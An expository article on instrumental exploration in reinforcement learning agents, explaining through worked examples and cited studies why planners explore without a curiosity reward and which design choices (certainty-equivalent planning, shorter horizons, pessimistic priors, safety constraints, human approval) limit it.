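# Limiting exploration that arises from planning rather than from a curiosity reward

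## How a planner comes to explore without being curious

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score. Exploration is behaviour that finds things out, such as pressing a button whose effect the program cannot yet predict or going out of its way to look at something. Often a program explores because its designer added a curiosity reward, a term in the score that rewards novelty, surprise or information for its own sake. But a program can also explore without a curiosity reward, seeking information because it should help with some other goal. This is called instrumental exploration, and it arises because plans tend to work better with more knowledge.

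People may want a system to explore less because an untested action may turn out badly, and some damage is permanent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed switching curiosity off, which deals with exploration produced by a curiosity reward. But instrumental exploration comes from planning itself, so limiting it means changing how the system plans, what it believes or what it is allowed to do.

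### Agents, rewards and beliefs

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as the controller of a robot or a program that plays a game. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a *reward*, which is a number. A *policy* is a rule that turns past observations into the next action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

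The *horizon* determines how many future rewards go into that total. With a horizon of T steps, the agent adds up T rewards and ignores any later ones. With an infinite horizon, it needs a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward of 1 counts as γ if it comes one step later and as γ² if it comes two steps later. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that discounting is needed because an endless stream of bounded rewards has a finite sum when γ is below 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 20 when γ is 0.95. So γ works as a soft horizon, and small increases near 1 lengthen it a great deal.

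An agent rarely starts with a full description of its environment. It may hold a *prior*, a set of probabilities over the worlds it could be in. When it gets evidence, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*, raising the probability of the worlds that made the evidence likely.

### Planning that includes future beliefs

In a Markov decision process, the simplest kind of decision problem, the state describes only the physical situation. A Bayes-adaptive problem adds to the state everything the agent has observed so far, or equivalently the posterior those observations produce. Each action can then change both the physical situation and the agent's beliefs. Opening a box, for example, hardly changes the room but may greatly change what the agent believes.

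The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the value of acting optimally from physical state s with belief b as a recursive equation, which in simplified notation reads:

V(s, b) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′, b′) ]

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next physical state, and b′ is the belief after updating on what happened by Bayes' rule. The equation has no term that rewards information. The agent explores only because the value of the next state depends on b′, the belief it will hold then. An action that leads to a more useful belief therefore gets a higher value now, even if it yields no reward in the meantime.

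*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a small worked example. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that yields a reward of 21 each time it eats. Eating at a nearby bush yields 150 in 10% of worlds and nothing in the rest. Each walk between the plants gives a reward of −5. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 21/0.05, or 420. Checking the bush, then staying if there is food and returning for good if there is none, has an expected value of 600. The optimal caterpillar therefore checks the bush, even though nine times out of ten it will find no food and have to walk back. If γ is below about 0.82, the optimal caterpillar stays on the weed.

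Lidayan and colleagues split the value of any such state into two parts. Here, h is the agent's current history and h₀ is its history at the start, before it has learned anything.

- The *value of opportunity* is V(s, h₀): what the present physical position would be worth to an optimal agent that still had only its initial beliefs.
- The *value of information* is V(s, h) − V(s, h₀): how much the expected return from that same position has changed because of what the agent has learned.

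The value of opportunity and the value of information add up to the full value V(s, h). The value of opportunity is high a few steps from a known goal and low near an icy cliff edge. Searching one wing of a maze and finding it empty contributes value of information, because the remaining search is shorter. Knowledge that cannot improve any later choice has zero value of information, however much of it there is.

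Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is rarely feasible. De Vries, He and colleagues (2026) write in *VariBASed* that maintaining beliefs and planning with them are both typically intractable, because the set of possible beliefs is enormous. Many practical algorithms ignore future learning. One is the certainty-equivalent planner, which acts as though its current best estimate were certain and would never leave the weed.

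Training can lead a network that is not an exact planner to explore for instrumental reasons, without anyone programming it to. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language-model-based network on slot-machine problems with three arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The training target was reward alone, with no bonus for exploring. Each problem stayed the same for a random number of rounds, 30 on average, and the network could see its own past actions and rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the network scored 0.70, while Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that explores by design, scored 0.61. When they cut the network's memory to 32 tokens, its score fell to about zero.

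The score also fell to about zero when the problem changed after every round, which Rentschler and Roberts took as a sign that exploration had vanished. That inference is shaky because Thompson sampling also scored near zero there. Without later rounds in which to use a discovery, average reward cannot show whether an agent explores. The planning account also doesn't explain why the network kept exploring in these slot-machine problems when the discount factor between rounds was zero, so that later rounds counted for nothing. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that variation in the network's reward estimates caused this. If so, the exploration came from neither curiosity nor foresight, and a method that targets either could fail to limit it.

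### Paying for information that has no use

A curiosity reward adds to an agent's score when it gains information, whether or not that information improves any later decision. The standard example is the "noisy TV", a screen that flips between images at random. An agent whose curiosity reward equals its prediction error can watch forever, because the next image never becomes predictable. Lidayan and colleagues built a version with eight states, with a TV near the start and the only real reward at the far end. Watching the TV always had zero value of information, but when they scaled the curiosity reward high enough, the agent reliably settled in front of it and collected almost none of the real reward.

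Curiosity rewards can even steer an agent away from the more informative experience. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play keeps the display running but does not reveal whether the alarm will ring. After each button press, the display shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour drawn at random, under a rule the agent already knows. A reward for surprising observations favours play at every discount factor between 0 and 1, because the agent can never predict the next colour. A Bayes-adaptive planner would have a reason to inspect if its reward depended on the alarm, and would otherwise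 be indifferent between the two modes.

People behave, in part, as though they had a curiosity reward. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave participants a long series of lotteries, each paying 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. Participants waited for each result while five cards turned over one at a time, and they chose which of two sets the cards came from. The majority colour in one set showed what the result would be, while the other set was uninformative. Participants knew that their choice had no effect on the odds. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only from a win. At 5 cents, choosing it lowered the expected payment from 10 cents to 7.5.

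An agent that maximised expected reward would be indifferent to the cards when they were free and would refuse them at any price above zero. The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. They took free information far more than half the time, and some kept buying at every price. Careless key-presses would also produce some purchases, so a comparison of two statistical models is stronger evidence than the purchase rate alone. A model in which information had only instrumental value fit 3 participants best, and one that added a penalty for time spent in uncertainty fit the other 37 best. A second experiment with 40 new participants found much the same purchase rate. Bennett and colleagues point out that a penalty for uncertainty and a bonus for information predict the same choices, so the data cannot distinguish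 them. The difference hardly matters for comparison with a machine, because either one amounts to an extra term in the reward.

Later studies found similar results. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested 565 people and estimated that they would pay an average of 1 cent, or 17% of the average expected reward, for useless advance notice. Part of that price may have been for something other than information, since people would pay 1.06 cents when the outcome was uncertain and still 0.72 cents when it was certain and there was nothing to learn. In *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023), volunteers accepted a hot probe on the forearm to learn a coin-flip result they could not change, and did so on nearly half the trials even when the heat was at the level they had rated as high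 pain. *Wouldn’t you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) reports on a study in which thirsty mice chose a port with informative smells 78% of the time, and still preferred it when it dispensed slightly less water.

Why animals should have such a taste is an open question. *Why do we seek information about the future?* (Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov, 2026) proposes that it serves as a good general estimate of what information is worth in natural environments, where knowledge that looks useless often turns out to be useful later. On that view, animals evolved a curiosity reward because they could not calculate the value of information directly. An agent that could do so would not need the reward. The essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* notes that such an agent might look curious to a naive observer while placing zero intrinsic value on information. The card experiment would distinguish it from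 a curious animal, because it would always refuse the informative cards at 1 cent, even though it might still cross a field to check a bush.

### The two-option example

The smallest problem in which both kinds of exploration can appear has two options and lasts T steps. The known option gives a reward of 1 per step. The untried option always gives 2 per step, with probability p, or always gives 0, and a single trial reveals which. The worst outcome is a wasted step, so the example involves no danger.

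If the agent never tries the new option, it collects T. Suppose instead that it tries on the first step. That step pays 2p on average. On each of the T−1 steps that follow, the agent takes whichever option has turned out better, which pays 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, an average of 1+p. The difference between trying and not trying is therefore:

2p + (T−1)(1+p) − T = −(1−2p) + p(T−1) = p(T+1) − 1

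The middle expression is the useful one. Trying costs 1−2p now and gains p on every later step. The total is positive, and the agent tries, when

p > 1/(T+1).

For p = 0.1, that means more than 9 steps. At 9 steps the two plans tie, at 10 trying comes out ahead by 0.1, and at 100 by 9.1. An agent that is going to try does best to try immediately, because taking the known option first teaches it nothing and leaves fewer steps in which to use a discovery.

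With an infinite horizon and discount factor γ, the later gains of p per step add up to pγ/(1−γ), so the agent tries when −(1−2p) + pγ/(1−γ) is positive. Rearranged, the condition is

p > (1−γ)/(2−γ).

For p = 0.1, this requires γ above 8/9, or about 0.89. As γ approaches 1, the smallest p that justifies a test falls towards zero. At γ = 0.99, the agent tries an option with only about a 1% chance of being good. A planner with γ close enough to 1 will test almost any option once, provided that a failed test uses up only one step.

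With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the agent's expected return is 21.1 before the trial, 40 after a success and 20 after a failure. By the definition above, the value of the information is therefore 18.9 after a success and −1.1 after a failure. The second value is negative because the initial estimate included the possibility of success. Averaged over both outcomes, the value is 0.9. This average can never be negative in a problem of this kind, because the agent can always ignore what it learned and act as it would have without it.

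Now add a curiosity bonus b, which the agent receives once, for making the trial. The advantage of trying becomes:

advantage = −(1−2p) + pγ/(1−γ) + b

With p still at 0.1, the trial lowers expected immediate reward by 0.8. When γ is 0.5, the later gains are worth only 0.1, so the agent tries only if b exceeds 0.7. Curiosity is then the sole reason for the trial, and deleting b stops it. When γ is 0.95, the later gains are worth 1.9, so the trial has an advantage of 1.1 without any bonus and the agent tries even if b is deleted. To prevent the trial through the reward alone, a designer would have to set b below −1.1, which penalizes the agent for exploring.

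An agent with γ = 0.5 and a bonus of 1 behaves the same as an agent with γ = 0.95 and no bonus. Both try the new option on the first step and then keep whichever option is better. Telling them apart would require changing b or examining how each agent computes its choice.

### Which quantity each lever changes

A lever here is a design choice that can reduce instrumental exploration. Some levers change a term in the advantage formula. Others leave the advantage at 1.1 but restrict how the agent can act on it, so the incentive to explore remains even while the restriction holds. The table compares each lever with deleting the curiosity reward, using p = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 unless a row gives other values.

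| Design choice | What it changes in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the curiosity reward | Sets b to 0 | Advantage stays at 1.1; the agent tries |
| Planning as though the best estimate were certain | Removes the later gain, pγ/(1−γ), from the calculation | The agent tries only if p exceeds 1/2 |
| Heavier discounting or a shorter horizon | Lowers γ or T | No trial once γ is below 8/9, or T below 9 |
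| Ending the horizon at the episode or the step | Sets T to the length of one episode, or to 1 | With T = 1, the agent tries only if p exceeds 1/2 |
| A pessimistic prior | Lowers p, or adds a disastrous payoff to the untried option | With payoffs unchanged, no trial once p is below 1/21 |
| Choosing for the worst plausible case | Replaces p with the lowest value the agent considers plausible | No trial if that lowest value is below 1/21 |
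| Safety constraints | Take the untried option off the menu until the agent has grounds to think it safe | Advantage stays at 1.1, but the agent cannot act on it |
| A human mentor | Moves the trial from the agent to the mentor | The agent can use the result without choosing the trial |
| Human approval | Makes the untried option available only after a human agrees | Advantage stays at 1.1; the human's answer decides |

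## Deleting the curiosity reward

Byrnes would keep a curiosity drive while a system learns the basics and switch it off afterwards. He is writing about "brain-like" AI, meaning future AI that learns the way he thinks a human brain does. In his account, last revised in January 2026, more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, starts with no knowledge and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, steers that learning with innate drives, which work like terms in a reward function. He thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in training. A system that knows nothing about the world or itself can't work out that information would be useful, so something has to push it towards information directly.

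A competent system no longer needs a curiosity reward to make it explore. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that already knows a great deal and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It may look for new information, and even for surprises, because it has learned that this helps with inventing things. People do the same. Byrnes describes reading a mind-numbingly boring book because it might help with something he really wanted to do, even though his curiosity pulled him toward almost anything else.

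He wants the curiosity drive turned off because an AI that values satisfying its own curiosity may do so at the expense of things people value. He imagines being inside a burning house while an AI outside is torn between rescuing him and finding out how people behave when they are on fire. Without the drive, the AI would still consider every way into the house, but only to get him out.

Byrnes's case for deleting the curiosity reward depends on instrumental exploration continuing, because that exploration keeps an AI competent once its curiosity is gone. He is therefore not offering deletion as a way to reduce instrumental exploration.

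A critic objected to Byrnes that an AI without a curiosity reward would stop updating its decisions as circumstances changed. It might overlook a fire hose or fail to notice the heat of the floor. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, plays chess very well without an innate drive to protect its queen. It learns from experience how much losing its queen hurts its chances, even though one might worry that lessons from old games may not carry over to new positions. He argues that a smart, self-aware AI that is plainly updating too little will notice this as well as we do and correct it.

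The AlphaZero analogy only partly addresses the worry. AlphaZero played itself over and over, so it encountered positions where it had lost its queen without having to seek them out. An agent that has stopped exploring may never find the evidence that it explores too little. Byrnes limits his claim to systems that are already sufficiently intelligent, and even for those he says only that deleting the curiosity reward would plausibly have no downside. He gives no test for when a system is intelligent enough.

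### Investigating without being curious

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, disputes some people's hope that any very capable AI would have to be curious and would therefore share at least one human value. He distinguishes between investigating things, having a drive to investigate them and valuing discovery for its own sake. A capable AI will probably have to notice surprises and study them until it understands them, but that doesn't show that it values discovery for its own sake. Soares compares this with survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, so it can reject plans that involve walking in front of trucks without any fear of death.

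*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online companion to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers information whose use nobody can foresee, which is the hardest case for this view. A curious person digs under an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and occasionally finds treasure. An AI without curiosity could study the record of such finds and adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawking in the bathroom, and of investigating odd patches of dirt when digging takes little effort. It might even remove a curiosity drive it started with, because calculation wastes less time on useless puzzles.

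The same essay gives an example of how much exploration such calculation can lead to. An AI that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake, and has a billion galaxies to work with, might use one galaxy and a million years to try every plausible kind, then make the best one forever. This is a thought experiment and not a prediction about real systems, but the reasoning is the same as in the two-option example, with a very long horizon.

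The writer Gwern doubts that AI needs a curiosity drive at any stage. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* lists the conditions that make curiosity useful. The environment must contain something unpredictable but learnable. The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward, remember it, and live long enough to gain more reward than it gave up while learning. If any of these conditions fails, curiosity isn't useful, so training will not produce it. Instrumental exploration also requires these conditions, but it doesn't require a curiosity reward, so a designer who deletes the reward leaves all of them in place.

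Gwern also describes ways to learn that don't require any individual to be curious. Copies of one network can pool their experience, practise in simulation or learn from recordings of people, including what he guesses are hundreds of thousands of years of video of things like idiotic stunts. Each robot in a fleet could even act on its own theory of the world until it succeeded or destroyed itself. The fleet would constantly run dangerous experiments, even though no single robot was curious.

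### What the deletion removes

Deleting the curiosity reward works when it is the agent's only incentive to explore. The standard example is an agent that stays in front of a noisy TV, and much of the research on curiosity rewards has tried to fix this behavior while keeping the reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) traces these attempts. Early designs rewarded prediction error, while later ones rewarded learning progress, the rate at which the error falls. An agent earns no reward for watching a random screen under the later designs, because its predictions don't improve.

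Rewarding learning progress still encourages a system to acquire useless knowledge. Byrnes worries that a system with only a curiosity drive might spend eternity finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in the endlessly intricate output of Rule 110, a very simple program. Clouds do become more predictable with study, so a reward for learning progress would not prevent this. Deleting the curiosity reward would prevent it, unless studying clouds served some other goal.

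*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that a novelty bonus may produce little exploration. The paper tested agents in a maze of 21 by 21 squares, where each piece of wall took a new colour at every step, drawn at random from five. Hitting a wall ended the episode, and the bonus was the only reward. An agent with a widely used novelty bonus, random network distillation, learned to avoid the walls but not to explore, because stepping back and forth between two squares already produced endless new pictures. The paper's own agent was trained to ignore whatever its actions could not affect, and this led it to search the maze branch by branch, backtracking dozens of steps where necessary.

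Some bonus-driven exploration is risky as well as useless. Badia and colleagues note that agents trained with random network distillation often keep "interacting with danger" instead of moving on, and suggest that this is one reason the bonus hurt their agent's performance in *Pitfall!*, a game full of hazards. In such cases, deleting the bonus removes a cause of dangerous behaviour, provided that the hazards don't also lie between the agent and something it wants.

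### Habits learned under the bonus

An agent that plans from an explicit reward function responds as soon as the curiosity bonus is deleted from that function. Deleting the bonus usually has no effect on a trained network until it is trained further, because the network acts on what it learned during training without using the reward function. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes this problem for agents that store an estimated value for each action, where bonuses already received remain in the estimates and changing the weight of the bonus affects only future rewards.

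Suppose an agent moves an action's stored value a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received for that action. Pressing a useless button used to earn a bonus of 1, so its stored value is 1, while the next best action is worth 0.2. After the designer deletes the bonus, the agent keeps pressing the button because its stored value is still higher. Each press now earns nothing and lowers that value by a tenth, so it takes 16 presses to fall below 0.2. The agent has to repeat the unwanted behaviour to unlearn it, which is a poor way to stop if each press does damage.

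One precaution is to shrink the bonus during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero by themselves once the agent understands its surroundings. In practice, bonuses may not fade this way. In *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023), Mark, Sharma and colleagues tracked the average bonus in two simulated tasks, a maze and a robot hand moving an object. The bonus never approached zero in either task, and it rose in the maze.

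Badia and colleagues made it possible to turn off the curiosity reward by training one network on 32 rewards at once. Each reward was the game score plus a novelty bonus multiplied by a different weight, from 0 to 0.3. The network received the weight as an input, so setting that input to zero selected a policy trained to maximize only the score.

This worked well in some Atari games. In *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent with the bonus weight fixed at 0.3 averaged −9.4, while the network trained with 32 bonus weights averaged 19.6 when the weight was set to zero. In *Pitfall!* the zero setting averaged 8,400 points, although a similar agent trained without any bonus never scored above zero. The zero-bonus policy had benefited from sharing a network with policies that were trained with the bonus.

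The bonus still had some effect when it was set to zero. At that setting the network scored 533 in *Breakout*, against 838 for the similar agent that had never had a bonus. Badia and colleagues suspect that features learned to seek novelty were interfering. The difference between the two ends of the range, 0 and 0.3, varied by game. The policies ended up much alike in *Q\*bert* and many other games, but behaved very differently in *Pitfall!* and *Beam Rider*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the 0.3 setting scored higher.

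That comparison is complicated because Badia and colleagues also gave the two settings different discount factors, 0.997 at curiosity weight zero and 0.99 at weight 0.3. By the 1/(1−γ) rule, turning curiosity off lengthened the agent's effective horizon from about 100 steps to about 333. A longer horizon makes instrumental exploration more worthwhile, so a designer who copied this switch to limit exploration would strengthen the instrumental motive to explore while weakening curiosity.

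Mark and colleagues tried something closer to Byrnes's schedule. They let an agent explore with a novelty bonus, recorded everything that happened, and then trained a new policy on the record using only the task reward. On two simulated walking tasks with rare rewards, an agent that never had a bonus reached the goal in 0% of attempts, compared with an average of 27.5% for one that kept its bonus and 73% for the retrained policy. On these tasks, deleting the curiosity reward after exploration worked better than keeping it, but deleting it at the start would have prevented the agent from succeeding.

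Retraining a network from scratch can help even if the reward is unchanged, so Mark and colleagues also trained a new policy with the old bonus still in the reward. It did much worse than the policy trained without the bonus, which is good evidence that removing the bonus mattered. But the retraining used a pessimistic algorithm, which assigns low values to actions missing from the recorded data. When they substituted an ordinary algorithm on two of their tasks, it failed to learn anything useful. Pessimism discourages untried actions regardless of the reward, so both the pessimism and the removal of the bonus worked against exploration in the final policy.

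Both groups measured success by task score, in environments that offered little new information once training was finished. An agent could pass either test and still explore extensively when a new task required it.

### A bonus that cancels itself out

There is a way to neutralise a curiosity reward without deleting it, and for this method there is a proof about what happens to instrumental exploration. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number that measures how desirable the agent's situation is, including what it knows. The bonus for moving from history h to the longer history h′ is then

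F = γφ(h′) − φ(h).

Suppose φ is 0 until the agent opens a certain box and 10 ever after, and γ is 0.95. The bonus for opening the box is 0.95 × 10 − 0, or 9.5. On every later step the bonus is 9.5 − 10, or −0.5. Discounted back to the moment of opening, these penalties total 0.5 × 0.95/0.05, which is also 9.5. The discounted bonus over the agent's whole future is therefore zero whether or not it opens the box.

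For any bounded potential, the middle terms of the sum cancel in the same way, leaving a constant that depends only on where the agent started. Researchers call adding a bonus of this form potential-based shaping, and an older theorem shows that it leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary Markov decision processes. Lidayan and colleagues extended the theorem to Bayes-adaptive problems. They proved that such a bonus never changes which way of exploring is optimal, and that no other form of bonus can guarantee this in every problem. Their caterpillar, for example, would check the bush exactly when it would have without the bonus.

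For a perfect planner, then, neutralising a curiosity reward in this way has the same effect as deleting it, and instrumental exploration does not change. Designers who want good exploration can take reassurance from the theorem, but it also means that the method will not work for those who want to reduce instrumental exploration.

Learners that plan imperfectly do respond to the bonus during training. Lidayan and colleagues trained a network on slot machines with two arms, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%, with ten pulls per machine. Without shaping, the network at first switched arms too much and was slow to learn to settle on one. With a potential equal to the number of pulls on whichever arm had paid out first, it learned to settle sooner and still reached the best strategy.

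When the network received that pull count directly as a bonus, it explored too little and never reached the best strategy. If the bad arm happened to give a reward first, the bonus made that arm worth pulling until the end. So a reward term can suppress instrumental exploration, but it has to be a new term that rewards the agent for repeating its choices. In this case, the term also rewarded the agent for ignoring evidence.

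An existing curiosity reward can't always be converted directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent settles on one fixed policy, the proof requires a potential based on accumulated knowledge to be bounded and never to fall. Prediction error rises and falls, so Lidayan and colleagues split it into two potentials. The first is the error of a fixed model at the current state, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. The first potential cancels out over time, as with the box, and watching a noisy TV cannot raise the second forever. The agent therefore keeps some of the early guidance that Byrnes thinks it needs, but has no lasting reason to keep watching.

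### Systems with no curiosity reward to delete

Many current AI systems never had a curiosity reward. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that agents built on large language models explore by chance, because the model's weights stay fixed while it works and variety comes from random sampling and from whatever enters its context. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in the usual training methods also comes mainly from randomness, in this case in choosing each token, the word or word fragment a model produces at each step.

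One exception is *CDE* (2025), which adds a curiosity bonus to the training of language models. The bonus is larger for answers the model finds improbable and is capped at a fraction of the task reward. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this rewards unusual output, which may teach the model nothing about its environment. Deleting such a bonus would make the answers less varied during training, but it would barely change an agent's reasons for opening a file or running a test.

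Amayuelas and colleagues also propose a test for curiosity, though they report no results from it. The experimenter gives the agent a choice between actions that serve its task about equally well, one of which is more informative. A curious agent should prefer the informative action, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the curiosity signal. If the preference remains, something else is producing it, such as a habit from training or a use for the information that the experimenter overlooked.

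### Exploration in agents trained on reward alone

Rentschler and Roberts come closest to testing what exploration remains in an agent that never had a curiosity reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, with deep Q-learning, a method in which a network estimates the total reward that will follow each available action. The target for each estimate is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, given a history that includes the latest result. An informative action can therefore receive a higher estimate, as in the Bayes-adaptive equation.

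Rentschler and Roberts used Frozen Lake, a small grid with a goal and several holes, as well as the three-armed slot machines. The only reward was 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps, so quicker routes earned a larger reward. Each grid, like each slot-machine problem, lasted for a random number of attempts. They expected exploration to need repetition, memory and a long horizon, and they weakened these one at a time. Scores again run from 0 (random play) to 1 (perfect knowledge).

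| Condition | Setting | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rounds before the problem changes | 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| | 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| | 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory, in tokens | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| | 32 | −0.052 | not given |
| Discount factor between rounds | 0.9 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
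| | 0 | no appreciable loss | 0.408 |

Repetition and memory correspond to two of Gwern's conditions, since repetition gives an agent time to use what it learns. Limiting either one to reduce exploration also hurts performance. For example, an agent that can't remember which arm is best can't exploit it. The score at 32 tokens doesn't prove that exploration stopped, since an agent with so little memory might keep trying arms and forgetting the results.

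Setting the discount factor to zero lowered the network's score only slightly on the slot machines, even though each round was a single pull and the network was learning to predict only the next payout. In Frozen Lake, the same change lowered its score by more than a third, even though the network could still take later rewards within an attempt into account.

Rentschler and Roberts attribute the slot-machine result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. In real Thompson sampling, the agent randomly draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from its beliefs, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. The draws vary more for arms the agent knows little about, so it sometimes pulls those arms. A network trained on immediate reward should output only an average for each arm, but they suggest that the details of a long history make its estimates vary almost unpredictably, much as random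 draws would. They think the network imitates Thompson sampling less accurately in Frozen Lake, where it has to estimate rewards many steps away.

As evidence for their account, Rentschler and Roberts ran many trials on machines with identical payout rates, starting each trial from a different stretch of random play. The network's choices differed widely across trials at first and converged as results came in. That pattern fits their account, but a simpler explanation is that agents with different histories have different evidence, so they could disagree early and agree later even if they always chose the machine that looked best. Rentschler and Roberts themselves say they have no theoretical account of the mechanism.

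Two features of the experiment's design limit what it shows about deletion. First, all the training data came from uniformly random actions. The network had no curiosity reward, but it learned from records in which a random player had already tried everything, so it never had to discover for itself that exploring is useful. This fits Byrnes's view that early training needs some outside source of exploration, and it suggests that in small problems the source need not be curiosity. Second, Rentschler and Roberts filled the network's memory with random play before each test. If any of that play came from the problem under test, the network could have gained useful information without choosing any exploratory actions.

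The researchers also inferred exploration mainly from reward. For Frozen Lake, they published a map of where the network spent its time over ten trials on one grid, and described its early behaviour as wide exploration. Yet 85% of its steps in the first three attempts were on the starting square and the one below it, and they acknowledge that some agents wasted time walking into walls. About 9% of those early steps ended in holes, compared with 0.2% after the seventh attempt. The network learned to avoid the holes partly by falling into them, which did little harm because every attempt began afresh.

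An agent may not need to value information to score highly on the slot machines. Suppose every payout rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so an untried arm has an expected payout of 1/2. After one failure, the estimate for the arm just tried drops to 1/3, and an agent that maximizes only the expected payout of its next pull will switch to an untried arm. After one success, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the agent stays. It tries new arms whenever its estimates for the old ones fall below 1/2, without curiosity, foresight or random draws. Rentschler and Roberts compared their network with Thompson sampling, a random player, an all-knowing player and a rule that mixes in occasional random pulls, but not with this greedy agent, so we don't know how much of the 0.704 it would have matched.

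## Planning as though the best estimate were certain

A certainty-equivalent planner has no instrumental reason to explore, because its plans leave out future learning. It uses its present belief b at every step of the plan, where the Bayes-adaptive equation uses the updated belief b′, so it assigns no value to improving that belief. After acting, the agent updates its belief on what it observed and plans again, still assuming it will learn nothing more.

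In the caterpillar example, planning as though the best estimate were certain removes more than half the value of walking to the bush. Averaged over the possible worlds, the bush yields 15 per meal. Lidayan and colleagues define the certainty-equivalent estimate as the expected return from choosing one policy now and never revising it. The best such policy involving the bush is to walk there and stay, which is worth −5 + 0.95 × 15/0.05, or 280. That is less than the 420 from staying on the weed, whereas the same walk is worth 600 to a planner that accounts for being able to turn back.

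In the two-option example, a certainty-equivalent planner compares an expected 2p per step with a sure 1 per step. Raising γ or T scales both totals equally, so the threshold stays at p = 1/2. Even an agent that cares about very distant rewards therefore has no reason to run a test.

The "best estimate" may be an average, as here, or the single most probable model of the world. BoMAI, a proposed design for a confined AI, plans with the most probable model. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) allow any estimate of the state in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*. A certainty-equivalent policy always takes the action that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. They point out that such a policy will never give up reward for a sensing action that reveals the true state.

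### Actions that steer and inform

Control theorists, who design controllers for systems such as rockets and chemical plants, have long studied this problem, which they call *dual control*. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, traces the idea to Feldbaum, who observed that the controller of an uncertain process must both steer it and probe it, disturbing it on purpose to learn how it responds. An action has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state of the system and how accurately the controller will know that state later.

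In some systems, a controller gains nothing by probing. Suppose it moves a vehicle by adding known pushes, and its position sensor has the same amount of random error everywhere. The pushes change where the vehicle is but not how precisely the sensor locates it. If the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and penalties grow with the square of the error and the effort, certainty-equivalent control is optimal. Planning as though the best estimate were certain doesn't worsen performance here because there was no instrumental exploration to remove. Corva notes that even an explicit reward for information would have no effect, since it would be the same for every action.

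The incentive to explore returns when the sensor's accuracy depends on position, as when a person walks closer to a sign to read it. In Corva's example, a controller can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and its uncertainty before the next reading has a variance of 2 either way. The sensor's error variance is 1 plus the square of the position, so it is 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2. After the reading, the remaining variance is 2/3 if the controller stayed and 10/7 if it moved.

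In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse published a proof that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty-equivalent control is optimal if and only if actions have no dual effect, meaning that they do not affect knowledge of the system's state. Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in the "only if" half of the proof and gave a counterexample in which actions have a dual effect but certainty-equivalent control is still optimal.

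*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies how this can happen when the only unknown is a number θ. The controller applies an input u and observes θu plus noise of variance 1. If its uncertainty about θ has variance P before the observation, the variance afterwards is P/(1 + Pu²). Starting from P = 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance unchanged, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to 0.1.

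A controller always learns more from larger inputs, but it may have no use for the knowledge. Wang and colleagues split the expected future cost into two parts. The first is a cost that depends only on the true θ, averaged over the controller's beliefs, and learning θ sooner cannot change that average. The incentive to explore comes entirely from the second part. In this model, a planner that kept only the first part would choose the certainty-equivalent input, even though its choice would still affect what it learned.

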